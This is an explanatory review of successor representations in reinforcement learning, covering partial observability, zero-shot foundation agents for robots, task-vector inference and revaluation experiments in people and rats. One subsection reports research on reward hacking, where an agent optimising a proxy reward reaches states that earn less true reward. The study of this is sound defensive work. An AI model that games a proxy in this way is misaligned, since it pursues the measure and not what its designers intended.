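All the methods so far assume that the agent knows its state. Suppose B and C look identical in the six-state maze, and the agent tosses a coin at A and turns left if it reaches B. A successor representation based on what the agent sees has one row for both places, with 0.45 on X and 0.45 on Z. The true row for B has 0.9 on X, and the true row for C has 0.9 on Z. If the reward is 10 at X and 5 at Z, the agent values both places at 6.75, although B is worth 9 and C is worth 4.5.

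The agent needs to base its predictions on something that distinguishes the two cases. It can use its history, since remembering its turn at A is enough here. It can also use a belief, which gives the probability of each hidden state given everything it has observed.

Vértes and Sahani (2019), in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, average the successor features over the belief. If the agent thinks it is at B with probability 0.6 and at C with probability 0.4, its predicted visits are 0.54 for X and 0.36 for Z, and its value is 7.2. In general, let μ be the expected features of the hidden state under the belief, and T the matrix that turns the current features into the expected features one step later. Then

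E[ψ | observations] = (I − γT)⁻¹ μ

With one feature per state, μ is the belief itself and the formula gives the belief-weighted average of the rows of M.

In their model, μ is the average activity of a population of neurons, each of which responds to one feature. The agent learns in alternating wake and sleep phases. In the wake phase, it uses real observations to improve its model of how hidden states change. In the sleep phase, it simulates hidden states and observations from that model and trains itself to recover the hidden features from the observations. A recurrent network can compute the formula by settling into a stable state, without inverting a matrix.

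The formula assumes that the hidden state alone determines what tends to happen next under the policy. This fails if the agent acts on its belief, because it may then turn left on one visit to B and right on another. Vértes and Sahani also describe an alternative that avoids this problem, in which the agent treats μ itself as its state and uses temporal-difference learning to predict how μ will change. They tested their approach in a box with an internal wall, giving the agent only noisy readings of its position. An agent that trusts such readings can mistake one side of the wall for the other. They report that their method supports learning in noisy environments where learning a good policy directly is infeasible.

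Predictive state representations describe the agent's state as a list of probabilities for tests, without using hidden states. A test is a sequence of actions together with the observations that might follow. In the maze, one test is "turn left and see X". It succeeds with probability 1 at B and 0 at C, so an agent that gives it a probability of 0.6 knows as much as one that believes it is at B with probability 0.6. After each real action and observation, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It can check every probability against experience, which it can't do for beliefs about states it never sees.

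A successor representation makes predictions from a state the agent already has, under one policy. The tests in a predictive state representation specify their own actions, and their probabilities serve as the state. *Successor Feature Sets* combines the two by defining successor features on a predictive state q, with features φ(q,a) = F_a q for some matrix F_a. The agent then needs a model to keep q up to date, which loses some of the simplicity that makes successor features attractive.

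### Zero-shot agents with memory

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) describes two ways FB fails when its observations are unreliable. If F receives poor observations, the agent mispredicts where its actions lead. If B receives them, the agent attaches rewards to the wrong states, so it computes the wrong task vector and pursues the wrong goal, even if it can act well.

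The remedy is to train a recurrent network to summarize the last 32 observations and actions, and to use this summary in place of the state in F, B and the policy. F·B then predicts visits to future histories instead of future states.

In one test, Jeen and colleagues added noise to the observations of three simulated robots or blanked them out 20 percent of the time. In five of the six cases, the ordinary forward-backward (FB) method scored less than half as much as FB with full access to the state. Giving it the last four observations together raised scores on two robots and lowered them on the third. FB with memory scored higher than FB with four observations on two robots and about the same on the walker. On the four-legged robot, it came close to FB with full access.

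Another test changed the dynamics. The agents trained on data from robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal mass and damping, without being told which was which, and were then tested on robots with 1 and 2 times the normal values. At 1, ordinary FB matched an FB agent without this handicap in two of the three environments, but at 2 it fell behind in all three. The agent with memory did as well as or better than every other method in every case.

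An agent can therefore adjust to some changes in its environment without retraining, if its training included different dynamics and its recent history is enough to identify the current ones. A successor representation for a single environment can't do this. However, the changes here were in two physical quantities that had already varied during training, so the results don't show whether the agent could handle a new kind of change, such as a blocked corridor that never appeared in the data. The data also came from an algorithm designed to explore widely, and Jeen and colleagues expect their method to struggle if the recordings don't contain enough information to infer the dynamics.

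## Giving a trained agent a new goal: methods and measured performance

After training, a behavioural foundation model has a set of features φ and a policy for every task vector z. To give it a new goal, we only need to find a suitable z, without changing the network's weights.

### From a reward to a policy

Tu and colleagues, who compared several sets of learned features in the previous section, follow the usual procedure. Suppose someone wants a simulated robot to walk:

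1. They write a reward function, such as a formula that is highest when the robot's torso is upright and moving forward at walking speed.
2. They draw a sample of states from the recorded data and compute the reward for each. Tu and colleagues use 10,000 samples for most robots and 50,000 for a humanoid.
3. They find the z that minimises the average of (φ(s)·z − r(s))² over the samples. This is ordinary least squares.
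4. They rescale z to a fixed length, which does not change the best policy.
5. They run the policy for z.

Step 3 has an exact solution:

z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[rφ]

If the features are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, this reduces to the formula that forward-backward (FB) agents use, with B in place of φ. With 100 features, the main computation is inverting a 100 × 100 matrix, which takes a fraction of a second. By comparison, each agent that Tu and colleagues trained directly on its task needed a million training steps.

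### Other ways to state a goal

To reach a single state g, an FB agent can skip the samples and use z = B(g). Tu and colleagues tested this on 50 target poses for a simulated humanoid, and the agent succeeded 50 percent of the time. When they instead gave the same agent a reward that increased as the humanoid got closer to the pose, and found z by least squares, it succeeded only 14 percent of the time. The network and poses were the same, so the difference came entirely from how they turned the goal into a vector.

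A person can also show the agent a motion to copy. An FB agent can track the motion by adding up the B vectors of the next few poses, as it would for several targets, and repeating this as the motion continues.

A person who cannot describe a goal in numbers may still be able to say which of two recordings of the agent they prefer. Suppose that, in the maze with food and water, the agent collects four portions of food and one of water in the first recording, and one of food and three of water in the second. If the person prefers the first, then 4w_food + w_water > w_food + 3w_water, so a portion of food is worth more than two thirds of a portion of water. Each further comparison narrows the range of possible weights. Tu and colleagues mention recent work that applies behavioural foundation models to preferences, and other work that uses instructions in ordinary language to retrieve policies.

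The task vector can also change along the way. Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, argue that successor predictions may be more reliable over short distances than long ones. Their agent picks a subgoal w, follows a policy π_w until it gets there, and then switches to a policy π that is good for the actual reward. It can value this plan using predictions it already has:

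V(s) = V^{π_w}(s) + [ M^{π_w}(s,w) / M^{π_w}(w,w) ] × ( V^π(w) − V^{π_w}(w) )

The fraction is the average discount for the time it takes to reach w. In the six-state maze with Y = 10 and Z = 5, suppose π goes right at both junctions and the agent uses the left-left policy to reach B, so the fraction is 0.9. From B, π is worth 9 and the left-left policy is worth 0, so the plan is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, the best possible return. Following π from A would earn 4.05. Stojanovic and Proutiere report that their method does better than agents without subgoals and matches the best hierarchical methods on goal-reaching tasks.

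### Humanoids

Humanoids are hard to control because they have many joints and fall over easily. In 2025, Andrea Tirinzoni and colleagues introduced FB-CPR, an FB agent for a simulated human body. BFM-Zero, from Yitang Li and colleagues, applies a similar approach to the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot with 29 joints. Both projects used recordings of human motion to guide training (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). An FB agent that collects its own data without guidance tends to settle into a narrow range of behavior.

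Tu and colleagues tested the five published versions of FB-CPR, which differ only in random seed, on 45 tasks such as crawling and raising the arms. They reported each version's return as a fraction of an expert's. The average was 0.50 with least squares and 0.61 with the method that Tirinzoni and colleagues recommend. The recommended method averages reward times B but gives each sample an extra weight of e^{10r}, so a sample with reward 1 gets about 150 times as much extra weight as a sample with reward 0.5.

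The agent achieved about three fifths of an expert's return on tasks it had not trained on. The gap between 0.50 and 0.61 suggests that part of the remaining loss comes from finding the wrong z, even when the agent already has a better policy for the task.

### How least squares ranks the wrong states first

Suppose a robot's state has two features, its forward speed and the height of its head relative to a crouch. In 90 of 100 recorded states, the robot is lying on the ground, with features (0, −3). In nine it is scrambling in a crouch, with features (2, 0), and in one it is walking upright, with features (1, 1). The goal is to walk upright, so the upright state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0.

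Least squares gives a weight of about 0.027 to speed and 0.001 to height. The fitted reward is then 0.028 for walking upright and 0.054 for scrambling, so the agent scrambles. Weights of 0.01 for speed and 0.02 for height would correctly rank walking above scrambling, with rewards of 0.03 and 0.02. But they would also give lying down a reward of −0.06, and because there are 90 such states, the total squared error would rise from 0.97 to 1.27, so least squares gives height almost no weight.

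These features cannot reproduce the reward exactly, but they can put the right state first. Tu and colleagues argue that this distinction matters because an agent can behave perfectly with the wrong rewards, provided that they lead to the same behavior. Their bound on the agent's loss makes this precise. Let r be the stated reward and r̂ = φ·z the fitted one, and let π* and π̂ be the best policies for each. Then

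V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖Δr‖∞

ΔM is the difference between the two policies' predicted visits. ‖ΔM‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences over all future states, for the starting state where that sum is largest. ‖Δr‖∞ is the largest error in the fitted reward at any state.

The proof splits the loss into two parts:

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) = [ V_r̂(π*) − V_r̂(π̂) ] + Σ ΔM(s⁺) Δr(s⁺)

The bracketed term is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy for r̂. The sum is at most the total size of ΔM times the largest reward error, which gives the bound.

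In the starting maze, X is worth 10 and Z is worth 5. If the fitted rewards are 7 and 6, the largest error is 3, but the agent still goes left twice, so its predicted visits don't change (ΔM is zero) and it loses nothing. If the fitted rewards are 5 and 6, the agent goes right. Its predicted visits then fall by 0.9 at B and 0.81 at X and rise by the same amounts at C and Z, a total change of 3.42. The largest error is now 5, so the bound is 5 × 3.42 = 17.1, while the actual loss is 4.05.

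Each policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so ‖ΔM‖₁ is at most 2/(1 − γ). Substituting that maximum gives the same factor as in the earlier guarantees for generalized policy improvement. The new bound can be much smaller, but computing it for a new task requires already knowing the best policy. It also assumes that the agent's policy for r̂ is exactly optimal, which a trained network's policy rarely is.

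### Correcting the task vector

Tu and colleagues' correction, which they call BLS, replaces the unknown ΔM with a rule of thumb. They assume that the best policy spends more time in high-reward states, so they try to keep those states ranked above the rest. They divide the samples into a high-reward set G and a set N containing all the others. Starting from the least-squares vector z_LS, they take 500 gradient steps to reduce

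log Σ_G exp(−φ(s)·z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s)·z) + λ E[ (φ(s)·z − φ(s)·z_LS)² ]

Reducing the first term mainly raises the lowest fitted rewards among the states in G, and reducing the second mainly lowers the highest fitted rewards among the states in N. In the walking robot example, these two terms would raise the weight on height and lower the weight on speed. The third term keeps the fitted rewards close to those of least squares, and λ controls how close. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about rankings is based on observation rather than proof.

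The correction was tested on OGBench, a set of simulated maze and object-handling tasks. Each number below is the percentage of goals reached, averaged over nine groups of tasks. HILP is another method for learning features without reward.

| Features | Body sensors, least squares | Body sensors, corrected | Camera, least squares | Camera, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
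| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| FB | 40.8 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

Every average rose, although some individual results fell. With FB features, for example, success in one of the larger mazes dropped from 52 to 46 percent. TD-JEPA gained so much with body sensors that it overtook FB, so a ranking of features can depend on how researchers compute z. Tu and colleagues chose λ separately for each row and type of input, from 0.3 to 20. Least squares had no such setting to tune, so the comparison may have favoured the correction.

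On 20 control tasks with a maximum return of about 1,000, the correction raised the average return over four sets of features from 563 to 619. On the humanoid tasks, it raised the average from 0.50 to 0.65 when starting from least squares, and from 0.61 to 0.70 when starting from the weighted average. Finding z for a humanoid took 1.4 seconds.

Adding features made least squares perform worse in one of the mazes. Tu and colleagues trained HILP agents there with different numbers of features and used the same number of reward samples for each. Least squares gave a success rate of 74 percent with 50 features and 9 percent with 500. An agent with more features has more weights to estimate from the same samples. With the correction, success stayed between 80 and 88 percent.

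Tu and colleagues also trained goal-reaching agents directly on the OGBench tasks, using the HILP approach and the same recorded data. These agents received the target state instead of inferring a task vector from rewards. They reached 37.7 percent of their goals. The zero-shot agent, which learned without the goals, reached 31.1 percent with least squares and 39.1 percent with the correction. The directly trained agents did better on some object-handling tasks, and the zero-shot agent did better in several mazes. Both agents failed most of the time, so this comparison does not show that either is close to the best possible performance.

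### Learning the reward by acting

The procedure so far requires a reward that someone can compute for recorded states. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, consider rewards that the agent can discover only by acting, such as a user's approval or the price of electricity. Collecting samples by acting at random may take a very long time and waste effort on differences that the agent's features do not represent.

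Bagot and colleagues use the agent's own policies to explore. After each step, the agent re-estimates the task vector by ridge regression:

ẑ = V⁻¹ Σ φR, where V = λI + Σ φφᵀ

The sums run over the states it has visited and the rewards R it received there. V is the matrix that Zhang and colleagues used to decide which recorded rewards to label, but here it helps the agent decide which policy to try. The agent picks the vector z that maximises

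ψ(s,z)·ẑ + √β × √( ψ(s,z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s,z) )

The first term is the return the agent expects from the policy for z. The second is larger for policies that lead to features the agent has seldom observed, and β sets its weight.

Suppose the agent in the food and water maze has observed the reward at X ten times, and it was 4 each time. With λ = 1, the agent estimates a reward of about 1 per portion of food and 0 per portion of water, which it has never observed. It expects 3.22 from going left twice and 0.81 from going right. The uncertainty is 0.94 for the left route and 2.43 for the right route, where most of the water is. If √β is 2, adding √β times the uncertainty to each expected reward gives 5.09 for left and 5.67 for right, so the agent goes right and learns the reward for water.

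Bagot and colleagues prove that the total return the agent gives up while learning is at most twice the sum of the exploration terms for the policies it chose. They leave open how slowly that sum grows. They tested the method only on a 9 × 9 grid, as a proof of concept. They searched over random task vectors z because optimizing z by gradient steps was unstable.

Thompson sampling is an alternative that works over longer runs. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible task vectors and follows the policy for a vector drawn at random from it, so it tries varied policies while uncertain and similar ones as it becomes more certain. Grigsby and colleagues draw a new vector at every step.

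In 2025, Harshit Sikchi and colleagues proposed two methods that adapt z without relying only on a linear fit to the reward. ReLA trains a small extra network to predict the part of the return that the features miss, then adjusts z to increase the total. LoLA adjusts z directly, using returns from short runs. Tu and colleagues tried both on OGBench with 20 episodes per task. Averaged over the five sets of features, LoLA reached 27.7 percent of goals and ReLA 20.8 percent. Least squares reached 28.7 percent and BLS 35.1 percent without any new episodes. These tasks give reward only at the goal, so an agent that rarely reaches it learns little from 20 attempts. Both methods might do better on tasks with more frequent rewards.

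If more training is possible, ordinary reinforcement learning can also fine-tune the retrieved policy. Zheng and colleagues report that policies from one-step FB are an efficient starting point for this.

### When the stated reward is a proxy

Even a perfect z only makes the agent pursue the reward it was given. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) study what happens when that reward is a proxy, an imperfect substitute for what the designer wanted. In their traffic control simulation, the proxy rewards high vehicle speeds, while the true reward depends on commuting time. In their pandemic simulation, the proxy omits political costs.

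Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as the way people currently do the task. They measure the correlation between a proxy and the true reward across the states and actions of that policy. Reward hacking happens when an agent optimizes the proxy and earns less true reward than the reference policy. A strongly optimized agent may reach states that the reference policy never visits, where the correlation puts no limit on the true reward.

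Suppose both rewards are rescaled so that their average is 0 and their variance is 1 under the reference policy. Liu and colleagues prove that a policy π improves on the reference policy's average true reward by at least

ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √( χ² − P² )

Here P is the average proxy reward under π, and χ² measures how far π's visits depart from those of the reference policy.

For example, a reference policy might spend equal time in each of four places, with a proxy reward of 1 at the first two and −1 at the others, and ρ = 0.4. A policy that divides its time equally between the first two places has P = 1 and χ² = 1, so it gains at least 0.4. A policy that stays at the first place also has P = 1, but its χ² is 3, and the guarantee falls to −0.90. The correlation fixes the average true reward of the first two places at 0.4, but not how it is divided between them, so the true reward could be −0.90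 at the first and 1.70 at the second. Because the proxy reward is the same at both, an agent that maximises only the proxy has no reason to visit both.

Liu and colleagues train policies to maximise this lower bound, the return under the worst reward consistent with the correlation. In a second version, they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, as successor-feature methods do, and look for the worst weights. The designer can also use those weights to see which features are most open to exploitation. Both versions achieved higher worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy. When the true reward depended on features missing from the proxy, the first version lost little performance, but the second lost more.

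The designer still has to choose ρ without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen ρ ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose control. They also trained a new policy for each proxy. An agent with successor features could at least evaluate its existing policies under many possible weights with little computation. Correcting z as Tu and colleagues do would not help with a bad proxy, because it only makes the agent follow the stated reward more closely.

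### Changing the environment as well

Grigsby and colleagues tested whether a behavioural foundation model can adapt when both the environment and the reward change. They compared it with meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many rewarded tasks and learns to adjust to a new one from a few episodes of its own experience.

The first test was a 9 × 9 grid with a random reward in each cell. The cell labels were shuffled in a way hidden from the agents, so a move to the next cell looked to them like a jump to an unrelated place. Each of the roughly 10¹²⁰ possible shuffles was a different environment. The agents had six episodes to find the best cell.

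In a single environment, the foundation model adapted to new rewards after training without any, whereas the meta-learning agent first had to train on many reward functions. With several training environments, the foundation model's performance dropped sharply, while the meta-learning agent improved. The foundation model could not tell the environments apart, so it had learned a policy that averaged over all of them.

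To fix this, Grigsby and colleagues added a network that turns the agent's recent states and actions into a list of numbers called the context. They trained it to predict the next latent state and to work out which action the agent took between two states. Both tasks are easier if the context identifies the environment. With the context added to its state, the foundation model could adapt again, and it did better on new combinations of environment and reward as the number of training combinations grew.

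They repeated the comparison with a simulated G1 robot, building on BFM-Zero. The robot had to copy human movements from 4.6 hours of motion recordings. In training, they varied the wind and set gravity between 0.8 and 1.2 times its normal strength. One agent trained without these variations. Three trained with them, and two of those also inferred a context. Each cell in the table gives the error under conditions like those in training, then the error under conditions outside the training range. Lower is better.

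| Agent | Joint positions | Velocity | Acceleration | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variation in training | 117.2 / 194.7 | 1.64 / 2.81 | 2.75 / 4.83 | 1.01 / 1.80 |
| Varied training, no context | 132.7 / 151.6 | 1.77 / 2.13 | 2.96 / 3.63 | 1.13 / 1.39 |
| Varied training, context from predicting states | 125.3 / 149.3 | 1.73 / 2.09 | 2.90 / 3.54 | 1.09 / 1.37 |
| Varied training, context from predicting latent states | 121.5 / 145.9 | 1.68 / 2.06 | 2.85 / 3.52 | 1.05 / 1.36 |

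The earth mover's distance measures how much the robot's poses differ overall from those in the recording. Grigsby and colleagues treat the agent trained without variation as the best case for familiar conditions. Varied training raised joint error by 15.5 over that agent's, and the better context removed 11.2 of the increase. Outside the training range, the context reduced the error by only about 4 percent. Varied training provided most of the protection there, since the agent trained without it did far worse. In one example, the robot without a context lost its balance while getting up because it moved as if there were wind from a particular direction.

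Grigsby and colleagues then combined the two approaches in an agent called MetaBFM. Two extra inputs to its policy set how much it follows a task vector, pursues the rewards it trained on, or explores. The researchers trained it on 10,000 simulated walkers with different bodies, rewarding only forward walking. On new bodies, MetaBFM walked about as well as the meta-learning agent when it followed the reward it trained on, but noticeably worse when it inferred a task vector. The meta-learning agent failed to follow new rewards for walking backward, crouching and walking in a crouch. MetaBFM with an inferred task vector kept improving well beyond the two episodes it had experienced in training.

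The method did not extend to new skills in a set of 50 robot-arm tasks. After training on 45, MetaBFM matched the meta-learning agent on those tasks but failed on the other five, where its success rate with an inferred task vector stayed near zero. Grigsby and colleagues then gave it a simpler new goal in all 50 environments: moving the gripper to a hidden target. It improved over many episodes with an inferred task vector, but its other modes stayed near chance. The researchers chose only targets close to places the gripper had already visited while exploring, and ran the experiment with a single trained agent.

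## Behavioural tests in people and animals

The designers of an artificial agent know what it stores, but researchers who study people and animals have to infer this from behavior, by changing part of a task and seeing which choices change. The three revaluation tests can distinguish between stored action values, a successor representation and a planner because each passes a different set of tests.

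Russek and colleagues point out that contingency degradation, a common procedure, does not work as a revaluation test. An animal first learns that an action brings a reward, and the experimenters then start giving free rewards as well. Because the animal experiences this change while it is still choosing whether to act, it can relearn the action's value.

### Relearning the second half of a sequence

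*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes the basic form of the task that Momennejad and colleagues gave to people. In the first phase, participants see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. In the second phase, the sequences start at their second stimulus. In the reward revaluation condition, the two rewards are swapped. In the transition revaluation condition, the third stimuli are swapped, and each still leads to its original reward. Participants then choose between the first stimuli of the two sequences, which they have not seen since the first phase.

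Suppose the first sequence originally led to a reward of 10 and the second to a reward of 1. In both conditions, the second stimulus of the first sequence now leads to a reward of 1, so participants should reverse their preference. Researchers had traditionally treated both conditions as measures of planning.

Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted less well after transition or policy revaluation than after reward revaluation. A planner should do equally well on all three, while a pure successor representation should not adjust to new connections at all. Russek and colleagues conclude that people may rely at least partly on a successor representation.

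A mixture of the two would produce this pattern. Suppose someone in the six-state maze averages the values from a planner and a stored successor representation, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4:

| Test | Value of left at A | Value of right at A | Advantage of the correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward revaluation | 4.05 | 8.10 | 4.05 |
| Transition revaluation | 5.67 | 6.48 | 0.81 |
| Policy revaluation | 4.86 | 4.05 | 0.81 |

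This person leans towards the correct choice in every test, but much less strongly when the connections or the best later choice has changed. If choices are noisy, the person will make more mistakes in those two tests. A person with a weight below 0.5 on the planner would usually choose wrongly in both.

Another possible explanation is that people plan, but learn new connections more slowly than new rewards. That would explain why they do worse after transition revaluation, but not why they do worse after policy revaluation, where only the rewards change. To explain both results, one would also have to assume that people find it harder to plan when they must work out a new choice along the way.

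### Repairing predictions that have gone out of date

Russek and colleagues simulated several agents on grids of 100 squares, running each simulation 500 times, to find out which agents could pass each test. Three of them used versions of the successor representation. SR-TD learns the ordinary successor representation by temporal differences. SR-MB stores one-step transitions and a record of its own past choices, and recomputes the successor representation before each decision. SR-Dyna updates its predictions between decisions by replaying remembered transitions.

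For the reward test, the agents wandered for 25,000 steps and then learned about a reward of 10 by starting on its square 20 times. For the detour test, they learned a route to a reward. The researchers then blocked the route and let the agents try the blocked move 40 times from the square beside the barrier. For policy revaluation, the agents made 20 trips to one reward from two starting points, then learned about a reward of 20 elsewhere by starting on its square.

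| Agent | New reward | Blocked route | Larger reward off the usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values with one step of look-ahead | fails | fails | fails |
| SR-TD | passes | fails | fails |
| SR-MB | passes | passes | fails |
| SR-Dyna with too little replay | passes | fails | fails |
| SR-Dyna with enough replay | passes | passes | passes |
| Dyna with too little replay | fails | fails | fails |
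| Dyna with enough replay | passes | passes | passes |
| Full planner | passes | passes | passes |

SR-MB fails the last test because of the assumption that information flows only one way in the brain. Russek and colleagues propose that the cortex or hippocampus predicts future states and passes these predictions to the striatum, a deeper structure that attaches values to them. Under this assumption, the brain has to predict states before it knows their value, so it can predict only what the animal usually does, not what would now be best.

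SR-Dyna avoids this limit because Russek and colleagues assume that replay between decisions can involve both stages. For a remembered transition from s to s′ after action a, SR-Dyna applies the update

M(s,a;·) ← M(s,a;·) + α [ 1₍s,a₎ + γ M(s′,a*;·) − M(s,a;·) ]

Here a* is the action in s′ with the highest value under the current rewards, and 1₍s,a₎ is a row with a 1 for the pair (s,a) and zeros elsewhere. If the agent replaced a* with the action it originally took in s′, replay would correct its predictions after a change in the connections between states, but not after a change in which later action is best.

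In the six-state maze, replaying the step from A to B once was enough to correct the prediction for going left. With an extra square between A and B, the agent would have to replay two steps after policy revaluation, first from the extra square to B and then from A to the extra square. In the opposite order, the extra square would be corrected but A would keep its old prediction. An agent that draws only these two memories, at random and with α = 1, needs four draws on average. Russek and colleagues gave their agent 10,000 draws for policy revaluation. A grid of 100 squares has at most 400 combinations of square and action, so each would come up at least 25 times on average if the draws were even.

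SR-Dyna and ordinary Dyna behave alike when they have plenty of replay, so experimenters can tell them apart only by limiting it. When rests are shorter or include distracting tasks, SR-Dyna should still adjust to new rewards, but Dyna should not. Full planning should instead suffer when a person is distracted while choosing.

Russek and colleagues review studies in which distraction at the moment of choice did not seem to impair reward revaluation, and in which people benefited from extra time before choosing in tasks that resemble policy revaluation. Both versions of replay could explain these results. In two experiments on rodents, interrupting the brain events that accompany replay slowed learning of spatial tasks, which both versions also predict. An experiment to distinguish the two versions would need to limit replay in all three revaluation tests.

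### Shallow planning, habit and replay

People could also simplify planning by looking one step ahead and using stored values from there. Russek and colleagues cite convincing evidence that people sometimes do this, and evidence that they can plan further. The agent that planned only one step ahead failed all three grid tests because its starting square was too far from the change. In a three-stimulus sequence, however, the second stimulus is only one step from the first, and participants relearn its value in the second phase. One step of look-ahead would therefore give the correct answer after either reward or transition revaluation, as it would in the maze after policy revaluation. This explains how people can succeed on such short tasks without full planning, but not why they find some changes harder.

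A mixture of planning and stored action values can explain partial adjustment. It cannot explain why preferences differ after a change in rewards and a change in connections, because it predicts the same preferences after both.

Replaying experience to update stored values also treats the two changes alike, since both require replaying the step from the first stimulus to the second. Replay that updates successor predictions treats them differently, because the predictions are still right after a reward change and need no replay. SR-Dyna with limited replay therefore explains the sequence experiments well, as does a mixture of a successor representation and a planner. Neither kind of replay can value an option that a person has never tried. Russek and colleagues give the example of tea jelly, which people can evaluate from what they know of tea and jelly, presumably by working out its value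 at the time.

### Mazes with moving barriers

Evidence on detours in animals is limited. Russek and colleagues describe Tolman and Honzik's classic results with rats as mixed. In several later studies, animals took the shortest alternative after finding their usual route blocked, but they had walked to the barrier from the start of the route. This gave them the experience an ordinary successor representation needs to correct its predictions along the route. Simon and Daw tested people in a changing maze and found that planning fitted their choices better than SR-TD did.

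de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, got a different result. They tested nine rats in a real maze and 18 people in a virtual copy. The maze was a square of 10 × 10 sections, with a hidden goal that stayed in the same place. The rats received chocolate milk there, and the people found a gold star linked to a payment. After training in the open square, the researchers removed sections to leave gaps that blocked the direct route. Every subject faced 25 layouts in the same order, with ten trials on each from different starting points and 45 seconds to reach the goal.

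The researchers compared each subject with a model-free agent, a planner that searched for the best route, and an agent with a successor representation. They moved each agent along the subject's path, so that it learned from the same experience. At every step, they converted the agent's values into probabilities for the available moves and checked the probability of the move the subject made. They fitted the learning rate and discount factor separately for each subject.

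The successor representation gave the best fit for 70 percent of the human trials and 60 percent of the rat trials. The model-free agent fitted worst in both species. To check whether this held for complete routes, the researchers also simulated each type of agent 100 times per subject, letting the agents choose their own moves. The planner reached the goal more often than the people and rats did in the first five trials on a layout. The successor agent did worse than the planner, but its routes were closer to the subjects' routes in both species. People also tended to have difficulty with the same layouts as the successor agent. The layouts that rats found difficult matched those of the successor agent and the planner about equally well.

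In one comparison, people's routes were closer to the planner's than to the successor agent's in the first five trials on a new layout, but closer to the successor agent's in the last five. One might expect the reverse, because a planner's map of the layout improves with experience. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that people plan when a layout is new and then switch to stored predictions, which take less effort. But later trials also had longer and more complicated routes, which may explain the change.

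The maze tests something different from the sequence experiments, because rats and people discovered the gaps while travelling towards the goal and the successor agent could update its predictions as it went. The agent's success shows that its gradual adjustment resembles theirs, but not that they would fail to find a detour if they learned about a gap without travelling to it. The comparison left out mixtures of agents, planners with limited depth and agents with replay, so some of the evidence for a successor representation may only be evidence against perfect planning. Rats also have other reasons to avoid the shortest route, such as staying safe from predators, which none of the agents took into account.

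### Choosing among earlier solutions

When a new goal arrives, a person might evaluate only the solutions that worked for earlier goals and choose the best of them. Generalized policy improvement with successor features predicts the same behaviour when each earlier solution is a single choice. People tended to solve new tasks this way in a 2021 experiment by Tomov, Schulz and Gershman, according to *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues, 2025). A minority of participants made choices more like those predicted by universal value functions, which tend to give similar values to similar tasks.

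Hall-McMaster and colleagues had 38 people play a gem-collecting game. On each trial, participants saw the market prices of three kinds of gem and picked one of four cities. Each city held a fixed number of each kind, which participants learned from feedback on their choices. The profit was the number of gems of each kind times its price, summed over the three kinds, so the gem numbers were the features and the prices were the reward weights.

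In the four training tasks, the third gem was always worth 0, and one of two cities was always the best choice. Participants learned this well, choosing the best city on 83 percent of training trials. Four new sets of prices then made one of the other two cities the best, and participants got no feedback on these trials. The profits for each choice were:

| Prices of the three gems | First trained city | Second trained city | First other city | Second other city |
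|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, −1 | 80 | −100 | −90 | 90 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 40 | 160 | 180 | 50 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 180 | −120 | 200 | 30 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 60 | 240 | −20 | 250 |

A planner with full knowledge of the cities would always pick one of the last two. An agent using generalized policy improvement over the two trained solutions would pick the trained city that paid more. Participants picked a trained city on 69 percent of test trials, and in 93 percent of those cases it was the better of the two. This rules out simple habit, because people who only repeated earlier choices would not have matched the city to the new prices so reliably.

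The participants lost very little by reusing solutions. Always picking the better of the trained cities would earn 165 per trial on average, compared with 180 for perfect choices and 77 for random ones. The participants earned 147. With so little to gain from considering all four cities, they may have reused solutions to save effort, and the experiment doesn't show that they would do the same if the difference were large.

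A planner with poor memory could also behave this way. Participants rarely visited the other two cities in training, so they had less chance to learn what was there. At the end, they estimated the number of gems in each city. People who made larger errors about these two cities also reused trained solutions more often, with a correlation of 0.49. However, the average error did not differ detectably between the cities, so poor memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

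Universal value functions are harder to rule out. The first three sets of test prices each resemble training prices for which the better of the two trained cities was the best choice. For example, prices of (2, −1, −1) resemble (1, −1, 0), for which the first trained city was best. Someone who judged cities by the similarity of the prices would make the same choices as someone who used generalized policy improvement. The fourth set, (1, 1, −1), resembles none of the training prices, so it is the clearest test of the difference. It also gave the weakest support for generalized policy improvement, because participants split evenly between the better trained city and the best city overall. However, brain scans from the experiment support generalized policy improvement, because they contained more information about the better trained city than about the best one. In the 2021 experiment, the test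 task was less similar to the training tasks, so similarity is a less likely explanation of its results.

In the gem game, participants make only one choice per trial, and the city's contents follow immediately. Because there are no future states to predict, the successor features are just the features themselves. The experiment can therefore show which solutions people consider when their goal changes, but not whether they store long-run predictions. The sequence and maze experiments test that more directly.

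## Successor-like codes in the hippocampus

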